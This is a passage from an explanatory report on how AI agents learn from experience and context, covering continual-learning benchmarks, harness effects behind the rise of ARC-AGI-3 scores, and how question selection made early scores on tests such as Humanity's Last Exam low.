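|---|---|
| Sales forecasting | 71% |
| Database exploration | 25% |
| Spectrum monitoring | 24% |
| Codebase adaptation | 23% |
| Cohort studies | 7% |
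| Poker | 3% |

Sales forecasting contributes almost half of the total. Without it, the average would be 16%. The gains on cohort studies and poker are too small to distinguish from zero.

The larger gains came on tasks where keeping a record helps. In spectrum monitoring, an agent does better if it remembers a channel that has gone silent. In the database, it can reuse a table name it found earlier. In sales forecasting, each year's problem supplies only the past year's sales for one store, so an agent that saved the earlier files has more data for estimating growth. It still has to fit a forecast, but standard statistical software can do much of the fitting. The agent gained little or nothing in poker and the cohort studies, where it has to infer a pattern that no single observation shows. Models on CL-bench also did better with stated rules than with laws they had to infer.

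Six tasks are too few to establish this pattern, and poker results are noisy. A gain from experience could also be mostly retrieval of facts the agent found earlier. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a system that keeps its experience may also have a longer context or do more computation, so a positive gain doesn't show what caused it. One possible control would give the agent the history of a different database with different conventions. If the gain remained, it couldn't have come from knowledge of the database being tested.

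Experience can also lower a model's score. Over the 120 poker hands, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) with no memory, but only 115 with a notepad. The same notepad method produced the largest gain of any system on sales forecasting.

Asawa and colleagues describe two kinds of failure in detail. One is overfitting to recent observations, which means treating the latest result as a general rule. In the sales task, an agent decided it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York and forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. A year later, it decided this was too low and forecast growth of 16% a year, which raised its prediction for 2039 from 228 to 499.

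The other is failing to reuse what the agent has already found. By the fifteenth cohort study, one agent had seen several earlier datasets with information about the patient groups missing from the current one. It dismissed those groups as belonging to "a different study schema" and submitted identical survival figures for all 28 of them, even though the relevant information was in its notes. On CL-bench, a judge could have labelled this "context ignored".

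The gain measure can be unreliable when the baseline comes from a single run. Asawa and colleagues ran each system only once without experience, although they usually ran it five times with experience, so an unlucky baseline can create an apparent gain. Without experience, GPT-5.4's poker winnings ranged from 81 to 142 big blinds across four of the memory methods, even though none of the methods had any memories to use. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) reduces this problem by using the average of five runs without memory as the baseline for every method.

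### Feedback and a second attempt

*Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, October 2026) has 120 tasks drawn from professional work, each with five levels. An agent has to pass each level to reach the next, and later levels can build on earlier findings. In one task, about an old processor design, the agent first works out which later bug fixes affect the design, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, prepares a security review and finally writes a notice for customers.

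The researchers ran 17 combinations of model and harness through the whole test twice. In the first trial, an agent could submit once per level. In the second, an agent that failed was told which rubric category it had failed and could try once more.

| System | One submission | Feedback and a second submission |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 42.2% | 47.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 40.2% |
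| Codex, GPT-5.6-Sol | 27.8% | 33.2% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.3% | 10.0% |

These figures are shares of all 600 levels. The median improvement over the 17 systems was 5.3 percentage points, but it doesn't measure learning the way the gain on Continual Learning Bench does. Agents kept their memories from task to task in both trials, so there is no score without experience to subtract. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that isolating retained knowledge would require a separate comparison in which the harness resets before each task.

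The improvement could also come from the extra attempt alone. Claude Opus 5 passed the first level of 95 tasks without feedback and 103 with feedback and an extra attempt. Models are inconsistent, so some of those eight additional passes might have happened without feedback. A third trial that allowed a second submission but gave no feedback would show how many. Some of the change is probably also chance, since DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenClaw did slightly worse when it had more help.

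The completion rates look low partly because an agent must satisfy every checklist item to pass a level, and levels average 27 items each. They also look low because failing a level forfeits all the later ones. An agent that passed each level it reached 80% of the time would complete only 54% of the levels on average.

In the second trial, the median system passed 55% of the second levels it reached and 80% of the fifth levels it reached. This increase may not be a learning curve. An agent reaches the fifth level mostly on tasks that are easy for it, so the pass rate could rise even if the agent learned nothing.

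### Twelve hours on one problem

A system can also improve within a single long task, as in ARC-AGI-3, where a model must learn a game by playing it. *EdgeBench* (2026), which the Chinese company ByteDance published in July, gives agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks in areas such as scientific analysis, software and formal mathematics. Agents can test their work freely and submit it to a hidden judge, which returns scores or other feedback. The best score so far at each point in the run forms a learning curve.

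Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 out of 100 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve. The researchers found that the average curves closely fit this formula:

score after t hours = ceiling / (1 + (m / t)^β)

Here m is the time needed to reach half of the ceiling, and β determines how steep the curve is. With a ceiling of 60, an m of one hour and a β of 1, the score would be 30 after one hour, 40 after two, 48 after four and 55 after twelve.

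The good fit isn't evidence of learning. A best-so-far score can never fall, and it would rise and then level off even if an agent only guessed at random and kept its best guess. Three other S-shaped formulas fit the data almost equally well.

A separate experiment on 17 tasks provides better evidence. It compared one continuous 12-hour run by Claude Opus 4.8 on each task with the best of six independent two-hour attempts. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the best attempts 36.1. Since both conditions had the same total time, extra attempts can't explain the difference.

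But the continuous run kept its unfinished work as well as its experience. A bricklayer who spends 12 hours on one wall will build it higher than any of six walls he spends two hours each on, even if he learns nothing about bricklaying. To separate the two effects, researchers could give each restarted agent the best solution so far but no record of earlier failures or feedback.

In one case study, feedback clearly directed the agent's work. GPT-5.5 tried to reproduce the analysis of the first detected gravitational wave and made 224 submissions in 12 hours, of which only 27 raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. The judge scored each part of the analysis separately, and the agent used those scores to find its main problem, the motion of the two black holes, which counted most towards the total. It then worked on that part and raised its score from 64 to 89 in about an hour. However,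 adjusting an answer until a judge's score rises may teach an agent little that it could use elsewhere.

*EdgeBench* also reports that learning speed doubles about every three months. The researchers measured speed as the improvement over two hours on 18 tasks where models' first attempts scored similarly, averaging about 7. This improvement grew roughly eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A larger share of newer models' submissions beat their previous best, so more frequent submissions don't fully explain the gain.

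Comparing models whose first attempts are equally good removes one advantage of stronger models, but a model that programs better will also improve a weak program faster, even if it isn't better at learning. The trend therefore reflects both learning from feedback and general skill. It can't continue indefinitely on these tasks because the maximum score is 100.

### What a small gain proves

A small gain can still be solid evidence that an ability exists. On Continual Learning Bench, the top system's gain has a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 29%, and all twelve systems had positive average gains. Gains also appeared in similar comparisons on other tests. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), working through tasks in sequence raised rewards in 13 of 15 combinations of model and subject. In *SCLATE* (2026), every memory set-up beat the same harness without memory for all ten models.

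*Learning on the Job* (2026) addresses whether repetition alone causes the improvement. Agents attempted the same 97 tasks several times, and their success rate rose with memory but stayed flat without it. Remembering their own experience added only 3.9 percentage points to a baseline of 6.4%, while remembering instructions added 10.6. The agents seem to have used what they were told better than what they had to work out themselves.

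An average over a short sequence can understate how much a system eventually learns, because the system starts with no experience to draw on. If its gain rose steadily from zero to 50%, the average would be only 25%. *Measure Learning at Steady State* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the later part of a longer run separately. Performance can also decline over a longer run. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which a model kept rewriting its stored memories. The memories helped at first, but eventually the system did worse than it would have with no memory.

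The best explanation of the small average gains is that current agents have a real but uneven ability to learn from experience. They can often reuse a fact or file they have saved. There is much less evidence that they can work out an opponent's strategy from a hundred hands of poker, and a higher average gain wouldn't add to that evidence if it came entirely from better record-keeping.

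## What later results showed about early low scores

A later rise in a benchmark's scores can help explain why the first ones were low. In March 2026, the best language models scored less than 1% on ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's set of puzzle games that a player has to learn by playing. By November, the top score was 100%. Several groups have run the same models with different set-ups, so we can partly separate the effects of the scoring formula, the harness and the models.

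### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games. Anyone can play 25 of them. The Foundation uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and keeps the last 55 for a competition. Each game uses a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but gets no explanation of what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so knowledge from pretraining should help little.

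*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the games. In one, the player has to cross a maze while disarming turrets. In the other, rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's previous path, and the player has to plan each path so that ghosts hold switches open. Every game has at least six levels. Random moves sometimes solve the first level, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

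These games are more like the CL-bench tasks that supply only data than those that supply a manual. The player must also decide which experiments to try.

### How the score works

A player earns points for each completed level according to this formula:

level score = (human baseline / player's moves)²

A player who needs twice as many moves as the baseline earns 25% for the level, and one who needs ten times as many earns 1%. Players who beat the baseline can earn up to 115%. The second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on.

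One public game, ar25, has eight levels, and the first is worth 1/36, or 2.8%, of the game's total score. Claude Opus 4.7 completed that level but earned only 0.15% for the game, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Opus 4.7 took 136 moves, while its successor, Opus 4.8, finished the level in 24 after working out by the fifth frame that two objects moved as mirror images.

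The baseline for each level was originally the second-best person's number of moves. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges two problems with this method. On at least one level, an early choice could put the lowest number of moves out of reach, so a lucky player could set a baseline that others had no fair chance of matching. The score for each level was also capped at 100%, so a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one could still score below 100% overall. ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median of those who completed the level and raised the cap to 115%. Scores rose by only about half a point for both people and models.

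ARC Prize (2026) launched the benchmark with the line "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The 100% means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed it, not that a typical person completes every game. On the public games, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%.

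Since the same formula gives an average person about 48%, it can't be the main reason that models scored below 1%. The Foundation stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level, so any completed level earns at least 1/25, or 4%. GPT-5.5's score of 0.43% therefore means it completed at most about 11% of the levels, counting later ones more heavily. The formula may have hidden some partial success, but GPT-5.5 failed to complete most levels within five times the baseline number of moves.

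### From under 1% to 100%

All the scores in this table are for the semi-private games.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard, original prompt | 0.5% |
| Before June | GPT-5.5 | Standard, original prompt | 0.4% |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard, revised prompt | 1.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard, revised prompt | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard, revised prompt | 30.2% |
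| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard, revised prompt | 62.7% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | Not stated | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* page also lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% in November. The page doesn't list the harness for these scores, but its GPT-6 score matches the one from the Provider Adapter.

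Some new models still score low on the benchmark. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model that Anthropic released in October, scored 2.8%. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6%, even though it solved 81.7% of the tasks in ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the benchmark.

### What the harness threw away

Models such as GPT-5.6 Sol reason privately before replying. The Standard harness passes the visible replies to the next turn but discards the private reasoning. It also drops the oldest turns once the history exceeds 175,000 characters. One frame of the game takes 4,096 characters, so the model can see roughly the last 40 frames. A person playing under the same conditions would have to work out the game again before each move, using brief notes and a record of recent moves.

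Models also sometimes wrote no notes. The original prompt mentioned that the model's entire reply would carry over to the next turn, but ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT and Gemini models still replied with only an action, such as "ACTION1". In June, the Foundation changed the prompt to invite notes explicitly. It did not retest the six earlier models, because that would have cost about $40,000. GPT-5.5's 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% therefore come from different prompts, and the change may account for part of the newer model's lead.

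OpenAI then changed two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol. One kept the model's private reasoning between moves, and the other replaced old turns with a summary instead of dropping them (compaction). The model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated a sixth as many tokens. Both scores are from the 25 public games, so the starting score differs from the 7.8% on the leaderboard. OpenAI had an interest in a better score, but ARC Prize found an even larger difference when it ran GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter uses the same two techniques, in whatever form the model's maker supplies them.

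In *When the harness decides success*, Lencevicius (2026) tried to separate the effects by changing the harness one step at a time. He ran Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheaper Google model, on four games.

| What the harness did | Average score |
|---|---|
| Dropped old turns and invited notes (Standard) | 9.2 |
| Summarised old turns and invited notes | 63.1 |
| Summarised old turns without inviting notes | 36.3 |
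| Summarised old turns and kept private reasoning (Provider Adapter) | 71.8 |

Summarising the history while still inviting notes closed 86% of the gap between the two harnesses. The exact percentages are unreliable because each is based on one counted run per game. When Lencevicius ran the Standard harness twice on the same game, the scores were 58 and 18. He also chose games where the Provider Adapter was already known to help a lot.

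The scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also suggest that summaries matter. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 35.2% with the Standard harness and 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. Those runs presumably had little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain probably came from better handling of the history. With the Standard harness, Astra did worse at low reasoning effort (17.5%) than with none, possibly because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which this harness keeps.

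Lencevicius also ran a simpler experiment that shows when forgetting hurts performance. A model saw a fact early in a task and needed it later, after the harness had dropped the turn that contained it. The model succeeded in all 200 trials when it could look the fact up again, but in 7.5% when it couldn't, about the rate expected from guessing among the ten options.

ARC-AGI-3 falls between these two cases. A player who forgets what a key does can press it again, but this uses an extra move, and the scoring formula squares the penalty for extra moves. If a model learns a game as quickly as a person but has to rediscover the rules so often that it takes twice as many moves, its score for the level drops to 25%. The harness and the scoring formula therefore made each other's effects worse.

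### A better model with the same harness

After Astra's release, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's from the Standard harness, and that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

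| | Standard harness | Reasoning kept and old turns summarised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% semi-private, 13.3% public | 38.3% public |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% semi-private | 99.9% semi-private |

The Standard harness discarded private reasoning and old turns for both models, so it can't have caused the 55-point difference between them by itself. Astra may have coped better by writing better notes. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact shorthand for objects, rules and plans, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". But taking good notes is a skill of the model that is useful for learning.

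The total rise can't be split into a fixed 55 points from the model and 37 from the harness, because the size of each contribution depends on which change is made first. Switching to the better harness added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games and 37 to Astra's on the semi-private ones. Astra could hardly have gained more, because its score reached the maximum.

The comparison between models also has weaknesses. ARC Prize's testing policy limits each run to $10,000, but Astra's best run with the Standard harness cost about $26,000. If the limit cut Sol's run short, part of the difference came from spending. OpenAI could also have trained Astra on large numbers of similar games. The Foundation thinks something like this happened with earlier versions of its benchmark, whether or not the companies intended it. For example, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's standard numbers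 for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt did not mention them. Such training would have improved Astra, but perhaps only at games of this type. The semi-private games give some protection because the Foundation gave them different mechanics from the public ones.

The newer model also did better in a separate comparison. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a harness in which a model writes a program to simulate the game, checks the program against what happens in the game, and stores what it learns. With this harness and the same two-hour limit per game, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 50.2% on the public games and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1%.

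### Why the Foundation uses one harness

The Foundation wants to measure how well a general-purpose model copes with an unfamiliar problem, and a harness can solve part of the problem in advance. It can even contain the whole solution, as with one the Foundation released that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves people made. The Foundation's human testers had no preparation or outside tools, and the Foundation argues that a truly general system wouldn't need special help either. A shared harness also makes it easier to compare models from different companies.

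The Foundation also worried that harnesses would work only on the games their designers had seen. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The game with the 97.1% score wasn't one of the three used to build the harness, so the harness carried over to at least one new game. The Foundation nonetheless concludes that such harnesses don't carry over to new games.

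OpenAI objects that the Standard harness tests its models under conditions that never occur in normal use. OpenAI trains the models to keep their reasoning during long tasks, and ChatGPT also keeps it. A harness that is identical for every model can still suit some better than others. For example, a harness that saves only visible text favours models that write their reasoning in their replies over models whose reasoning is hidden.

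François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted part of this objection. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he says he would ban harnesses designed for the benchmark but allow general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both its Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses. The Standard score measures how well a model does with only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter score measures how well it learns when it can keep its work, which is more relevant to whether a model can learn a new game at all.

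### Questions that models had already failed

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, January 2025) is a collection of difficult questions written by experts in many academic fields. In the original paper, the best model answered 8% of the full set correctly. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. That model used tools, which can supply facts or calculations that a model lacks, whereas the original models had none. The test mostly measures knowledge and reasoning from pretraining, so it provides little evidence about context learning, but it does show that the choice of questions can produce a low first score.

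Phan and colleagues tested proposed questions on several leading models and generally rejected those the models got right. They acknowledge that this is partly why the first scores were so low. The 8% therefore doesn't mean that the best models of the time could answer only 8% of difficult expert questions.

Suppose two models each answer 60% of a large pool of questions correctly, and whether one gets a question right is unrelated to whether the other does. If a researcher removes every question the first model gets right, the first model scores 0% on the rest and the second scores 60%, although the two are equally good. Real models miss many of the same questions, so the difference would normally be smaller.

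Selecting questions that a model failed can also make the model seem to improve when it retakes them. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, it will fail about 500 on the first attempt. A test made up of those 500 would seem beyond the model's ability, but the model would answer about half of them correctly on the next attempt.

The early score was low partly because Phan and colleagues chose questions that earlier models got wrong. That selection can't explain why a later model answers 74% of them, at least with tools, so much of the improvement is probably real.

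ARC-AGI-3's first scores are harder to attribute to selection. The Foundation rejected games that fewer than two people could complete and levels that random moves could solve too often. It tested some AI systems while designing the benchmark, but its stated conditions for including a game didn't require language models to fail. A looser kind of selection still applies, because researchers tend to release a new test when models have nearly mastered the old one, and the Foundation says it makes new versions as AI improves. By November 2026, the best scores were 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

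Scores rose similarly fast on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest group of problems in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 later scored 88%. The later score is for a revised version of that group, so the two may not be exactly comparable.

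These cases show that a very low score can be out of date within a year or two, but not that every low score will rise so quickly, since people remember the tests on which models made dramatic progress. Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slower. The test came out in 2019, and the winner of a competition the following year solved only about 20% of its private tasks. Language models did poorly on it until late 2024.

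### Whether the ability was there all along

A new model's success doesn't show what an older model could do, so Astra's 62.7% isn't evidence of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. To find out whether an older model could learn from context, researchers have to retest it under better conditions.

Several groups have done this with ARC-AGI-3. Fox and colleagues let models write and run code and gave them a complete, searchable log of every move and frame. With this help, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.4% on the public games and GPT-5.5 scored 41.2%. Both had scored 0.5% or less on the semi-private games with the Standard harness. The difference between the two sets of games can't explain most of that gap. Opus 4.8, for example, scored 4.9% on the public games and 1.5% on the semi-private ones under the same conditions.

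Without the log, the same coding agents scored between 15.7 and 21.0 points lower, so Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 must still have scored more than 20%. Part of the gain therefore came from writing code and keeping files. In one run, a newer model wrote a program that replayed all its earlier moves to check its theory of the game. Human testers couldn't do that, since ARC Prize notes that they had neither code nor a scratch pad. The scores measure the model and its tools together. But the model still had to think of possible rules and decide how to test them, so both older models could learn a good deal about an unfamiliar game when they had a full record of it.

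Some attempts with harnesses still scored low, however. ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, to play the games with memory and code. OpenClaw's May 2026 entry in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 5.2% on the public games. Memory and tools are evidently not enough unless the model and harness use them well.

The early failures also included mistakes that a better memory wouldn't necessarily have fixed. ARC Prize read through 160 replays and reasoning records from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and found that the models often noticed what a key did without working out what it was for. They also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout. In one game, Opus 4.7 wrongly thought that clicking teleported its character, but the first level could be completed without the right theory, and the model finished it in 37 moves. It kept the same theory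 on the second level and never recovered. Completing the first level was therefore poor evidence that it had learned the game. Lucky or shallow successes pose the same problem for the nascent-capacity argument.

ARC-AGI-1 is a clearer case of an ability that models acquired later. In its puzzles, the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of grids. The Foundation reports that ever larger models made little progress until companies developed models that reason at length before answering. In March 2026, even the newest models still did poorly without such reasoning. The low scores from 2019 to 2024 therefore seem to reflect an ability that models of the time lacked.

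Early low scores on ARC-AGI-3 reflected both restrictive test conditions and a real weakness in the models. GPT-5.5 could learn far more than its 0.4% suggested, but Astra did much better than its predecessor under the same conditions. Restrictive conditions are a weaker explanation for low scores on CL-bench, where a leading model can read the whole context with every task, so a better harness has no discarded history to restore. This may be why the best procedure tried so far with GPT-5.1 added only 5.6 points there, while keeping the reasoning and summarising the history nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. If a future model solves 90% of CL-bench, that will show how quickly models overcame the weakness, but it won't show that GPT-5.1 never had it.
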